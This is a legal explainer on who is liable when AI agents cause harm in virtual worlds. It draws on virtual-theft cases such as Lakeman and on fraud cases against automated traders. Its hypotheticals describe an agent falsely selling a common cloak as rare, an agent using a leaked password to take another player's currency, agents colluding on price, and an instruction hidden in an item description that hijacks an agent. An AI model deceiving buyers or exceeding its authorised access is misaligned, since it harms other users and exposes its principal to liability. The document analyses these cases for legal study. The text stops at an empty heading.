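# Harms inside virtual worlds and the liability of autonomous AI agents

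## Virtual worlds, AI agents and how law assigns responsibility

A virtual world is a lasting online space that many people share. Users act through an account or an avatar, an on-screen figure that represents them, and most virtual worlds have their own goods and currency. Online role-playing games are the oldest large examples. In Second Life, which the San Francisco company Linden Lab opened in 2003, residents build and sell things, rent land and talk, but there is no game to win. Roblox, where users make the games that other users play, had 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 and bookings (roughly, what users paid in) of $1.7 billion, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026).

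People have stolen, cheated and harassed one another in virtual worlds for about thirty years, and courts and the companies that run these worlds have had to decide how to respond. AI agents, software that pursues a goal without a person approving each step, can now trade and talk there too. When an agent causes a loss, someone has to decide who is responsible. The earlier decisions are an obvious place to look, but most were made on the assumption that a person was at the keyboard.

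### Goods, money and the operator

A sword in an online game is a record in a company's database, but only one player can hold it at a time, as with a steel sword. Lawyers call such things rivalrous. A song file is not rivalrous, because copying it leaves the original in place. Scarcity gives the sword a price, which players have long paid in ordinary money.

Second Life officially linked its currency to real money. Around 2007, about 270 Linden dollars bought one US dollar on Linden Lab's own exchange, according to *IP and Business*, an article from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO. Linden Lab's founder, Philip Rosedale, said in August 2007 that 830 residents were making more than $1,000 a month. The sums have since grown much larger. Roblox's creators earned over $1.5 billion in 2025 by exchanging its currency for cash through the company's programme, according to figures in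 GamesBeat's *Roblox stock rises 20% after earnings*.

The company that runs a virtual world is its operator. It writes the terms of service, the contract that every account holder accepts, and reserves broad powers for itself. Under an older version of Linden Lab's *Terms of Service*, the company may change or remove any part of the service without notice, make a virtual good more common or worth less, and close an account for any reason without a refund. The company owns the "bits and bytes" on its servers, and account holders have no property interest in their currency, their goods or the account itself. The terms are also inconsistent, since one clause lets account holders keep whatever copyright they have in the things they make, while a later clause denies them any intellectual property interest in those things.

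MIT Technology Review (2007) noted that Linden Lab, which operates Second Life, ran the currency exchange and promoted business opportunities on its website, while its terms described the currency as a "limited license right" that it had no duty to redeem. The magazine's writer concluded that the money was real for as long as Linden Lab let it be. *Licensing of Virtual Goods* (2012), which also covered World of Warcraft and games that sell items for cash, found that operators had ultimate control in almost every case and that players often did not understand the licences they had accepted.

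These terms govern the relation between a player and the operator, so they do not settle whether one player can steal from another. A library book can be stolen from a borrower who does not own it. The operator's control of the database also gives it a power that no police force has over ordinary goods. It can reverse a trade, return a stolen item or create a duplicate. Linden Lab's terms, however, do not oblige it to intervene in disputes between users.

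### From scripts to agents

Linden Lab's *Scripted Agent Policy* already allows avatars controlled by a computer, but the account's owner must declare them. One user's programs may send a combined total of no more than 5,000 messages a day. They also may not buy land on Linden Lab's mainland, a rule introduced after people used programs to grab parcels priced below market value. An owner who breaks the policy can lose the account.

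Unlike these programs, an AI agent works out its own steps toward a goal. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, defines agents as systems that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user without continuous supervision. In current agents, a large AI model typically does the planning, and the software around it, called scaffolding, connects it to a browser, a mailbox or a game. A script that buys any sword under 50 coins will do only that. An agent instructed to make money might buy swords, or it might describe swords falsely because that sells more of them, without anyone having programmed either step. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a similar example in which two competitors' agents collude on price without either company knowing.

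According to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), the minutes of a text-chat network, people kept bringing in OpenClaw and Hermes agents although the network's policies forbade them. Several owners sent emails suggesting that they believed the policy did not apply to their agents. The network's staff assume that a language model may at any moment do anything that the software connecting it to the outside permits.

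### Ana's agent

Suppose a player, Ana, has an account in an invented virtual world whose currency trades against the dollar and whose terms match the Linden Lab clauses above. She subscribes to an AI agent, gives it access to her account and tells it to trade goods for profit. She sets no other limits and does not look at individual trades. For two weeks the agent trades and her balance grows. Then it sells a stranger a common cloak as a rare one, for the equivalent of $400.

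Ana may have broken the terms before the first trade, because they forbid her to let "another individual" into the account, though it is unclear whether software is an individual. A more important clause makes her responsible for everything that happens through her account, "whether or not you authorize the activity", so she cannot defend herself against the operator by saying that the agent did it. This clause does little for the buyer of the cloak, because he is not a party to her contract and normally cannot enforce it.

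Four parties might be held responsible in the case of the cloak. Ana is the user. A trading company in her place would be called a deployer, a broader term for anyone who puts an agent to work. The developer made the agent, though "developer" often covers several firms, such as one that trained the model and another that built the product around it. The operator runs the world and might have spotted the false listing. The fourth party, if there is one, is an outside wrongdoer, such as someone who hid an instruction in an item's description that the agent read and followed.

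The Law Commission explains that AI systems currently have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Scholars have proposed changing that, but for now either a person or company is liable for the harm or nobody is. The Commission calls it a "liability gap" when nobody is liable, but does not treat every gap as a failure of the law. People and companies also cause harm for which no one is liable. A gap matters when leaving the victim to bear the loss defeats the purpose of the relevant legal rule.

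### Routes to liability

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. In English law, theft and fraud both require dishonesty. If Ana told the agent to lie, it was her tool and the case is straightforward. If she told it only to make money, a prosecutor can point to a false statement but perhaps to no one who knew it was false. The Law Commission considers a similar case, in which a company lets an AI system write to investors, the system learns that false statements bring in more agreements, and no employee reads the messages. The relevant English offence covers recklessness as well as knowledge, but even recklessness requires that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. Because a company has no mind of its own, the law has to treat some human being's act and state of mind as the company's, which lawyers call attribution. If no human knew about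 the false statements or the risk of them, there may be no guilty state of mind to attribute to the company.

Negligence requires less. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a harm that was reasonably foreseeable. The Law Commission doubts that an agent's unpredictability would defeat the last requirement. Its example is a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The exact mechanism need not be foreseeable. It is enough to foresee that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child, however unlikely that is. The makers' better defence is that they tested the robot thoroughly and took every reasonable precaution, in which case they breached no duty.

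It is less clear how liability is divided among the developers, deployers and users of an AI agent. The fullest English treatment is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published this legal statement in July 2026, and it covers only unintended harm. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind it, summarises the result in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but the developer of a general-purpose model is mostly not liable for uses it could not foresee. On this view, a firm that sells a trading agent for virtual worlds is more exposed to liability than the firm whose general-purpose model runs inside it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer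 liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, under the statement, a developer is also more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. If an outside wrongdoer misuses the system, developers and deployers will probably escape liability unless the system was obviously dangerous.

The buyer of the cloak suffered a purely financial loss by overpaying, and courts in England and the United States are slow to award damages in negligence for such losses. Careless false statements are a partial exception. Whittaker reports that a person who held out a chatbot as speaking on their behalf will generally be liable for its negligent misrepresentations. Ana's agent spoke through her avatar, under her account name, which looks much like holding it out as speaking for her.

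Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In the Taskforce's view, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person and so has committed no wrong. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully. If Ana worked for a trading firm and carelessly deployed the agent as part of her job, the firm would be liable for her wrong.

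Product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product, and under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The Act covers AI inside physical goods such as robots but, according to Whittaker, probably not pure software, although the Law Commission intends to review the point. So in England the cloak's buyer probably cannot rely on product liability. Other legal systems set different limits on which products are covered.

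The remaining claim is breach of contract, for which the claimant need only show that a promise was broken. Ana has one contract with the operator and another with the agent's developer. The parties to a contract can divide the risk largely as they like, which in practice favours whoever drafts it. Interface notes that businesses at the end of an AI supply chain often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they had little power to negotiate.

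### How much a ruling counts

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the courts below it in the same jurisdiction. Outside that jurisdiction it is persuasive authority, so a judge in Ohio may follow an English ruling because it is well reasoned but doesn't have to. Civil-law countries such as the Netherlands have no formal rule of binding precedent, though lower courts there usually follow the supreme court.

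In a binding judgment, only the reasoning that the court needed to reach its result binds later courts. Judges often add remarks about situations that the case does not raise, which lawyers call obiter dicta. One example is a remark about how the law might treat more capable software in future. A later court may find such a remark persuasive but does not have to follow it.

The most quotable rulings in American lawsuits often come before anyone has proved anything. A defendant who files a motion to dismiss argues that the claim fails even if every fact the claimant alleges is true. A judge who denies the motion decides only that the claimant may try to prove those facts, while a judge who grants it because the alleged facts would not support a claim has ruled on the law. A preliminary injunction orders a party to do something, or stop doing it, until the trial. The judge grants it partly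 by predicting from an incomplete record who will win, and the final judgment may favor the other side.

Juries give verdicts without reasons, so a conviction gives later courts little guidance on the law unless the judge's legal rulings are reviewed on appeal. A hung jury, one that cannot agree, decides nothing, and the prosecution may usually try the case again. Settlements also leave the law unchanged. A suit over land that Linden Lab had confiscated in Second Life was settled, which left the question unresolved, according to a reader's comment under York University's *Linden Lab’s Second Life Taking on Too Many Lives*.

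Some texts have influence without legal force. The Taskforce's statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically). An operator's decision to ban a player does not bind courts, but it can show what a remedy looks like when it takes a day instead of three years. Surveys and experiments are evidence that a harm can happen or of how often it does, but they do not establish who should pay for it.

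### Five questions for an old case

A precedent about human players applies to an AI agent only if the facts it rested on are also present in the agent's case. Five questions help to identify those facts. Not all of them matter in every type of case. For example, a fraud prosecution depends on the answer to the third, a question that may not arise in a product liability claim.

1. Was the interest protected? The law has to recognise the thing that the victim lost. If a thief empties Ana's account, she loses currency worth real dollars, yet under the terms she owned none of it. A ruling that virtual goods can be stolen would help her whether the thief was a person or a person's agent.

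2. Who acted? In most of the old cases a player typed the lie or took the sword. Ana's agent composed the cloak's description by itself. A court could treat the sale as Ana's own act, on the ground that the agent was her instrument, or look for an earlier act by someone else, such as the developer's release of a faulty product.

3. Whose state of mind counts? Ana never saw the cloak. A court might ask what she knew when she gave the instruction, what the developer had learned from testing, or what the operator knew after the first complaint. The answers may differ, and so may the moment at which each of them should have stopped the agent.

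4. What had the participants consented to? Players of a pirate game accept that other pirates will rob them. They do not accept that someone will guess their password. It is harder to say whether people who joined a world full of people have agreed to bargain with software that never sleeps, and a rule like Second Life's, that owners must declare their automated avatars, bears on the answer only if other players can see the declaration.

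5. Who could have prevented the harm? Ana could have set a spending limit or read the listings. The developer could have tested whether the agent stays honest when honesty costs money, and the operator could have held large trades for a day. Interface would let this question do most of the work, moving liability from user to developer as the user's control shrinks. Its model is the British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for the way the car drives itself. Ana is not quite in that position, since she could have looked at the trades at any time and chose not to.

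## Criminal appeals on stolen game goods

Higher courts have answered the first of those questions, whether the law protects what the victim lost, mostly in cases about RuneScape, a fantasy role-playing game from the British company Jagex in which players build up wealth and equipment. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a conviction for stealing an amulet and a mask in the game. In January 2026 the Court of Appeal held in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026) that the game's gold pieces are property that can be stolen under the law of England and Wales. Both rulings are strong authority on what counts as property, because senior judges decided them on points of law, but they are weak authority on software that acts by itself, because both cases concerned a person accused of taking the goods on purpose.

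### The amulet and the mask

According to TechnoLlama's *All your loot are belong to us*, two boys stopped a 13-year-old cycling home from school on 6 September 2007 and forced him to go to one of their homes. They beat him and threatened him with a knife until he logged in to RuneScape and dropped an amulet and a mask. One of the attackers, who was also logged in, picked them up.

The district court in Leeuwarden convicted both boys in 2008 and sentenced them to 200 and 160 hours of community service, according to DutchNews' *Boys convicted of Runescape virtual theft* (2008). The violence was clearly criminal. The theft charge was harder because Article 310 of the Dutch Criminal Code covers only the taking of a *goed* (good), and Dutch courts had already refused to treat PIN codes, computer data and the calling minutes in a phone subscription as goods. According to the translation in game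 designer Raph Koster's *Text of the ruling in the Dutch VW property case*, the judges distinguished the amulet and mask from a PIN code because the victim had possessed and actually controlled them. Only one player could have the mask at a time, whereas several people can know the same PIN.

A second Leeuwarden court convicted the pair again in 2009, and one of them took the case to the Supreme Court. His lawyer argued that the items were neither tangible nor material and, unlike electricity, had no economic value. He drew the comparison because the Supreme Court had long ago held that electricity can be stolen. On 31 January 2012 the judges rejected his argument. Claims Journal's *Online Game Theft Earns Real-World Conviction* (2012) reports their reasoning that the items had value to the boy because of "the time and energy he invested" in winning them.

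The English Court of Appeal in *Lakeman* summarised the rest of the Dutch court's reasoning. To the Dutch court, it did not matter that the amulet and mask were virtual, because they existed independently and had a monetary value inside and outside the game, or that Jagex still owned them, because "belonging to" someone in Article 310 includes being in that person's possession. The Court of Appeal found this reasoning of only limited help, because the Dutch court was interpreting a different word in a different legal system and had been influenced by its own old ruling on electricity.

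### 705 billion gold pieces

*Lakeman* concerns Old School RuneScape, a version of the game that typically has more than 100,000 people playing at once. Players earn gold pieces by doing tasks, and can trade them on an in-game exchange or hand them directly to one another. The only official way to turn money into gold is to buy a bond from Jagex, for £6 at the time, and trade it to another player for gold. Earning the same amount by chopping wood in the game might take 15 hours. Players can't officially turn gold back into money, and Jagex's rules forbid selling it outside the game. People sell it anyway, through trading websites and the chat service Discord. In 2018, when the gold disappeared, these sellers charged about £2.70 for as much gold as a £6 bond would bring.

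Andrew Lakeman worked for Jagex as a content developer and had no authority to enter players' accounts. The prosecution alleges that he got into 68 rich accounts, by hacking or by using the credentials of staff who help players recover lost passwords, and took about 705 billion gold pieces, which he sold for Bitcoin and ordinary money. Jagex put their trading value at £543,123, the figure used in the indictment. That is roughly 77 pence per million pieces, the rate on a black market that exists only because players break Jagex's rules. At the price of bonds, the same gold would have cost around £1.2 million.

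Lakeman faced one charge of theft, one of gaining unauthorised access to a computer with intent to steal, and three of money laundering. All five depended on the gold being property, because if taking it was not theft in law, there were no proceeds of theft to launder.

Before any trial, Lakeman's lawyers asked the judge at Cambridge Crown Court to dismiss the charges. The judge first applied a test from a 1965 House of Lords case, *National Provincial Bank v Ainsworth*. Under it, property must be definable, other people must be able to identify it and take it over, and it must have some permanence. He accepted that gold pieces passed this test but still ruled for Lakeman, for two reasons. First, the gold was not rivalrous enough, because every piece is like every other, the supply is infinite, and one player's wealth does not stop a newcomer from becoming wealthy too. Second, the infinite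 supply made the gold resemble pure information, which nobody can steal under English law.

### The appeal

The Court of Appeal thought the judge was wrong to start from *Ainsworth*, which is about rights that people can enforce against each other in the civil courts. The Theft Act 1968 has its own definition of property in section 4, which covers money and all other property, including "other intangible property". Lord Justice Popplewell, who gave the judgment, read this as covering anything that people would normally describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason to exclude it.

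Popplewell had precedents for letting the criminal law go further than the civil law. A drug dealer can be guilty of stealing another dealer's drugs, though no civil court would help the second dealer get them back. In a 1987 appeal from Hong Kong, the Privy Council held that a company director could steal textile export quotas, because people freely bought and sold them and dishonest dealing could deprive the owner of their benefit. Both are true of gold pieces. Lakeman's barrister objected that nobody trades gold "freely" when Jagex forbids its sale for cash. Popplewell answered that a customer who dishonestly sells a hire car is a thief, even though the rental contract forbids the sale.

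The court also had to decide what the property was. The defence pointed out that no gold moves when one player pays another, and that Jagex's servers instead delete one piece of data and write a new one. The judges considered this irrelevant, because the property is the gold piece that a player can see and spend. Someone could in theory copy the data behind it to another computer, but would not then have any gold. The judges quoted the Law Commission's comparison with a banknote, whose serial number anyone can copy without becoming richer.

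This also answered most of the argument about information. In *Oxford v Moss*, the leading English case, a student took an exam paper, read it and returned it. Prosecutors could not charge him with stealing the paper, because he had never meant to keep it, and the court held that the questions were not property. The Court of Appeal explained the case as a rule about knowledge. Knowledge differs from a gold piece because it exists in people's heads and someone who passes it on still has it.

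The judges considered gold pieces rivalrous and compared them with paper clips, which are interchangeable and can be made without limit but are still property. The Crown Court judge had asked whether new players could obtain their own gold, but rivalrousness concerns the gold a player already has. If she spends it, nobody else can use it, and if she transfers it, only the recipient can. The defence replied that Jagex can delete anyone's gold at any time. Popplewell compared this to lending someone a candle while keeping the right to burn it, since if either person burns the candle, the other can't. Gold pieces also need some permanence to be property, but the requirement is low enough that a melting ice lolly meets it.

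These arguments reflected a worry about what would follow if the defence won. English law defines robbery as theft with force, so if the defence was right, two boys who repeated the RuneScape attack in England could not be convicted of robbery. The judges called that result surprising and unsatisfactory. Computer misuse law would cover breaking into an account but not taking the gold, and the defence had named no other offence that would cover taking it.

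### If the operator owns everything

Jagex's terms resemble Linden Lab's. A player has a licence that the company can revoke at any time, the currency is "not your own private property", and Jagex may delete it. In *Dutch Supreme Court 2012*, the legal scholar Arno Lodder therefore objects that theft normally deprives an owner of something, but the owner of a RuneScape item is the game's producer, which loses nothing. Koster had made a similar point against the 2008 ruling, arguing that if control is what counts, Jagex had far more of it than the boy did.

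The law of theft does not protect only owners. Under section 5 of the Theft Act, property belongs to anyone who has possession or control of it, as well as to anyone with a legal right in it, and it can belong to several people at once. The Court of Appeal held that players have enough control over the gold because they decide how to use it, even though Jagex could take it away. The prosecution's indictment was weak because it described the gold as belonging to Jagex, but section 5 helped because the gold could belong to both Jagex and the players. Taking the gold can still be theft even though Jagex could replace it at almost no cost, just as a payment is still stolen if a bank can refund it.

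The court's reading of the terms is less secure. Jagex supplied only one of the documents, and a detective found the others on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Some of those dated from 2020, two years after the alleged thefts. After the hearing, Lakeman's side disputed whether the documents were admissible. The judges worked from an assumed set of terms and left the parties free to argue later that the real terms made a difference, though the judges very much doubted that they did.

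Neither case tested a game whose rules allow players to rob each other. The law professor Greg Lastowka, writing on the blog Madisonian, thought that a law against theft could conflict with the rules of such a game, but that the Dutch court avoided this problem because the attack took place entirely outside RuneScape's rules. Using a colleague's credentials to empty accounts also falls outside the game's rules. An AI agent that took a rival's gold ruthlessly but within the rules would be much harder to prosecute, regardless of whose mental state was at issue.

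### What *Lakeman* leaves open

The judges held that gold pieces in Old School RuneScape are property that can be stolen. Their ruling binds the Crown Courts of England and Wales. They said that courts must examine other in-game assets case by case, so the ruling does not automatically cover a cosmetic costume that its owner cannot transfer.

The court added that gold pieces would also satisfy *Ainsworth* and the Law Commission's definition of rivalrousness, but stressed that the Theft Act did not require this. In *Pixel plunder* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin takes these remarks as a sign that the gold may be property in civil law as well. Mishcon de Reya's *Is virtual currency real property*, from another firm, treats them as non-binding, which is the safer reading. The Law Commission first thought that in-game assets would not qualify as civil property, because they depend on one company's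 system and licences. It then left the question open, and in 2024 described most in-game purchases as very unlikely to qualify.

Parliament has not settled it either. English law traditionally divided personal property into physical things that can be possessed and rights that can be enforced only by suing, such as debts. Digital assets fit neither group well. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be the object of property rights even if it belongs to neither group. The Act does not list which things qualify, and its explanatory notes leave that to the courts, though they mention in-game wealth among the assets Parliament had in view. *Digital property law risks overreach after 2025 Act*, in Solicitors Journal, warns that English law may extend property too far and that the available remedies may depend heavily on how a court classifies a virtual asset. The Act changes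 little for theft, since section 4 of the Theft Act 1968 already covered intangible property.

Lakeman applied to the UK Supreme Court on 27 March 2026, according to the court's case page, *R v Lakeman*. The court has since refused him permission to appeal, according to Wiggin's *From loot to litigation*. The Court of Appeal's ruling therefore stands, but it decided only a preliminary question, before any jury had heard evidence. The case can now go to trial, where the prosecution would still have to prove that Lakeman took the gold and did so dishonestly.

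A player who mainly wants stolen items back may do better to sue the game company. In *Li Hongchen v Beijing Arctic Ice* (2003), Li had spent two years and about 10,000 yuan on the online game Red Moon before a hacker took his virtual weapons. The operator refused to tell him who had received them. A Beijing court found that weaknesses in the company's servers had made the intrusion easy and ordered the company to restore the weapons. Li won without identifying the thief or proving the thief's state of mind. The ruling does not bind courts outside China, but the same kind of claim would work just as well if the hacker had been a program.

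### Bitcoin in Australia

Connor Yeates (a pseudonym) was a cybercrime officer in the Australian Federal Police. In January 2019, officers searching a property found a list of 24 words and a device for storing access to Bitcoin, and a colleague sent Yeates photographs and asked what the words were. Prosecutors allege that he recognised them as a seed phrase, a backup that lets anyone who has it restore access to the coins, and used it to move 81.6 Bitcoin to himself. The coins were then worth A$492,607, according to the High Court of Australia's *Short Particulars of Cases* (2026).

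His defence is that Bitcoin is a string of code in a shared database, and therefore information, which cannot be stolen. The state of Victoria defines property in the same words as the English Theft Act. In November 2025 its Court of Appeal ruled against him, saying that seeing Bitcoin as only data is like seeing a coin as only a metal disc. He is charged with stealing the Bitcoin, not the 24 words. If he had only read the words, the owner would still have had the coins. The English judges found this reasoning helpful when they distinguished the gold from its code, although Victoria's court had relied on the civil tests for property and they did not.

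Yeates appealed to Australia's highest court, which heard the case on 14 August 2026. The High Court of Australia's *Connor Yeates (a pseudonym) v. The King* (2026), the court's page for the case, listed no judgment as of 4 December. Even a win for the prosecution might not help owners of virtual goods much. In their written argument to the court (High Court of Australia's *Respondent's Submissions* (2026)), the prosecutors themselves called the RuneScape gold a "weaker case" for property, because the game's controllers can create or destroy it and no individual can do that with Bitcoin. A win for Yeates would not bind English courts, but future defendants in Lakeman's position could cite it.

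The High Court listed a civil case, *Poulton v Conrad*, for the day before. Conrad had paid Poulton A$10,000 in 2013 to invest in Bitcoin, and received 1.5 Bitcoin less than Poulton had told him he would get. Conrad sued for conversion (dealing with another person's goods as if they were one's own) and detinue (wrongfully refusing to hand goods back), and a magistrate in Tasmania awarded him damages. On appeal, two of the three judges dismissed Poulton's challenge on procedural grounds, because he had earlier accepted that Bitcoin could be possessed. The other judge, Justice Estcourt, ruled on whether it could be, and described Bitcoin as a third kind of property, intangible but capable of possession.

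### Ana's gold, stolen twice

English law defines theft as dishonestly appropriating property belonging to another with the intention of permanently depriving the other of it. Appropriating something means treating it as one's own. Suppose English law applies to Ana's virtual world and her agent has earned her $2,000 worth of the world's currency. An intruder buys her password from a criminal website, moves the currency to his own account and sells it.

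This is close to the allegation against Lakeman. The currency is at least as likely to count as property as RuneScape gold, since it trades openly against the dollar. It belongs to Ana because she controls the account. The agent did all the trading, but section 5 refers to a "person" having possession or control, and the agent is not a person. The intruder knew the money was not his and sold it, so there is little doubt that he meant her to lose it for good. It is no defence that software earned the money. The Dutch judges' remark about the boy's time and energy doesn't fit Ana well, as she may have been asleep while her balance grew, but the English judges relied on the gold's market value, and the Dutch judges partly relied on market value too. If the intruder had instead tricked the agent into paying him, the prosecution would face the separate question of whether anyone can deceive a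 program.

In the second version, Ana is asleep again. Her agent, still instructed to make a profit, finds a password that another player pasted into a public chat by mistake. It logs in as him and sends $2,000 worth of currency to Ana's account. She did not ask for this, and nothing the agent had done before suggested that it would do so.

The victim lost the same thing Ana lost in the first version, so under *Lakeman* it counts as property belonging to him. The rest of the definition is harder to satisfy. English courts decide whether a defendant was dishonest by first establishing what he actually knew or believed, then asking whether ordinary decent people would call his conduct dishonest. Ana knew nothing about the transfer and had no intention regarding the other player's money. The developer's staff had never heard of that player. The agent may have produced text noting that the password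 belonged to someone else, but the agent cannot be a defendant. The prosecution can therefore prove that the victim's property was transferred without his consent, but it has nobody to convict.

The answer changes if the prosecution can show that a person had the missing state of mind. If Ana ordered the raid, the agent was her tool and she is guilty. If she watched it empty two accounts last week and then ran it again with the same instructions, a jury could infer that she intended it to empty a third. A vague suspicion that it might misbehave would not be enough, because theft requires intention, not just recklessness.

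Ana can also commit theft after the agent has taken the currency. Under section 3 of the Theft Act, a person who comes by property without stealing it appropriates it if she later keeps it or deals with it as its owner. Suppose the agent takes the currency on Monday and the victim sends Ana proof on Friday that it is his. If she reads the message and keeps the currency, she is acting dishonestly, and the theft takes place on Friday. An agent that acts alone can therefore delay its user's liability, but it does not protect her permanently.

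The delay matters if the agent works fast, because by Friday it may have sold the stolen currency to an innocent buyer and spent the proceeds on cloaks. Prosecutors could not easily charge Ana with money laundering for keeping the cloaks, for the same reason that all five of Lakeman's charges were at risk. Laundering requires the proceeds of a crime, and if nobody had a guilty mind on Monday, there may have been no crime.

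Conversion might fill part of this gap, since it does not require dishonesty. A person who sells someone else's bicycle, honestly believing she owns it, is still liable for its value. English courts have so far confined conversion to physical things. If they followed Justice Estcourt and extended it to intangible things, and if they accepted game currency as civil property, the victim could sue Ana without proving what anyone knew. He would still have to persuade the court that the agent's transfer counted as her act.

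## Trials and appeals over tricking automated traders

A thief who guesses Ana's password takes her gold without anyone's consent. Suppose he instead messages her agent and lies about the market, and the agent sells him the gold for a tenth of its value. Fraud is the natural charge because the agent agreed to the sale, but fraud usually means lying to a person, and no person read his message.

Courts have faced this problem mainly in cryptocurrency markets, where programs have traded with one another for years and one bad trade can cost millions. In two Manhattan cases, defendants extracted about $110 million and $25 million from automated systems, and federal judges acquitted them of wire fraud. Because these are trial court rulings, other courts may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them. Singapore's Court of Appeal had earlier decided a civil dispute over whether a trade between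 programs at an absurd price should stand. Of the three rulings, that one deals most directly with whose knowledge counts when no person is monitoring the trades.

### Borrowing from Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. Users could borrow cryptocurrency against the value of their positions on the platform, with no other collateral.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango Markets and made them bet against each other on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* describes how he then bought large amounts of MNGO on three outside exchanges, which drove the price up, and borrowed against the account that had bet on a rise. When he sold the tokens, the price fell, and he borrowed against the other account's gains.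 The loans emptied the platform of $110 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Four days later, Eisenberg announced on Twitter that he had done it and that it was legal. His lawyers told the jury the same thing, arguing that Mango Markets had allowed the trades, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*.

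In April 2024 the jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025, but not all for the same reason.

The two commodities convictions failed on venue. American prosecutors have to bring a case in a district where an essential part of the crime took place, and Eisenberg was not in New York when he made the trades. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the government relied on a vendor whose Manhattan staff had helped to spot the manipulation, and on an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. Subramanian held that neither the detection nor the failed withdrawal was an essential part of what Eisenberg did. WilmerHale notes that the judge still found he had manipulated the price, and that prosecutors in another district could potentially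 charge him with it.

The wire fraud conviction also had a venue problem, according to Venable, but it failed on the substance too. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements, carried out over electronic communications. Eisenberg had not written anything to the platform, but the government argued that by pressing the "borrow" button he implied that his collateral was sound and that he would repay. Subramanian found insufficient evidence that he had represented anything false. The platform had no terms of service, no rule against manipulation and no requirement to repay. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge as writing that the button could just as well have read "access collateral". The program had measured the collateral at its actual market value, so Eisenberg had not misstated its value either.

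Eisenberg also argued more broadly that an automatic platform lends to anyone whose numbers are high enough, so nothing he represented could have influenced it. The judge accepted this too. The argument makes sense for a program that only reads prices, but less sense for one that asks applicants about their income and lends according to their answers.

The government's appeal, filed on 22 December 2025, attacked both arguments. Prosecutors wrote that to borrow means to intend to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compared the algorithm to the software banks use to approve loans. People controlled the algorithm and paused the platform in response to Eisenberg's trades. The bank comparison is a good answer to the claim that nobody can defraud an automatic lender, but it doesn't identify a false statement.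 The user guide might, because it gives a meaning to the word "borrow" on the button. The appeal was still undecided in early 2026. A win could restore the jury's wire fraud verdict without a second trial, but prosecutors would also have to overcome the venue problem.

### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

The victims in *United States v. Peraire-Bueno* were trading firms that ran "sandwich" bots on Ethereum, a blockchain that records transactions in batches called blocks. The order of transactions within a block affects the prices people pay. A sandwich bot looks for someone about to buy a token, buys it first to push the price up, and sells as soon as the other purchase has gone through. The practice is legal, but many Ethereum users hate it, and few felt sorry for the firms.

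In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set a trap for trading bots on Ethereum. They operated validators, the computers that add new blocks to Ethereum. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, they placed eight bait transactions, and the bots committed money to trading around them. The bots' trades were supposed to stay hidden until the block was final. The brothers sent a signed summary of the block, with two fields falsely set to zero, to a relay, a program that passes blocks to validators. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers then replaced the bait with their own transactions, leaving the bots with tokens they could not sell. The operation took about 12 seconds and brought in roughly $25 million.

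Prosecutors charged the Peraire-Bueno brothers in 2024, mainly with wire fraud. They said the brothers had presented themselves as an "honest validator", one that handles blocks in the expected way. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank, objected in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the group told the court that the prosecution would impose a "novel and alien code of conduct" on people who run validators.

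Judge Jessica Clarke refused to dismiss the charges in July 2025. A defence motion in another case, published by Courthouse News (2026), quotes her as saying that an indictment must explain what the misrepresentations were, how they were false and material, and where the defendants made them. The government still had to prove all of this at trial.

It did not persuade every juror, and Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation. By then, half the jurors had at one point broken down in tears. One juror said afterwards that they agreed on the facts but struggled to apply the law to them, Insurance Journal reported. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* describes their task as deciding "who, if anyone, was defrauded". David Yakira, whose company ran some of the bots, testified that they proposed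 more than 10,000 transactions a day. He had gone to bed with $14 million and woken up with nothing. Because he was asleep when the bots made the trades, he could hardly say that he had believed the bait himself.

The lawyers also disagreed about what the brothers had to know to be guilty. According to DL News, prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty even if they did not know their actions were illegal. Ignorance of the law is rarely a defence, but wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and a person who sincerely thinks everyone in a market uses the same aggressive tactics may not have that intent.

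### The acquittal

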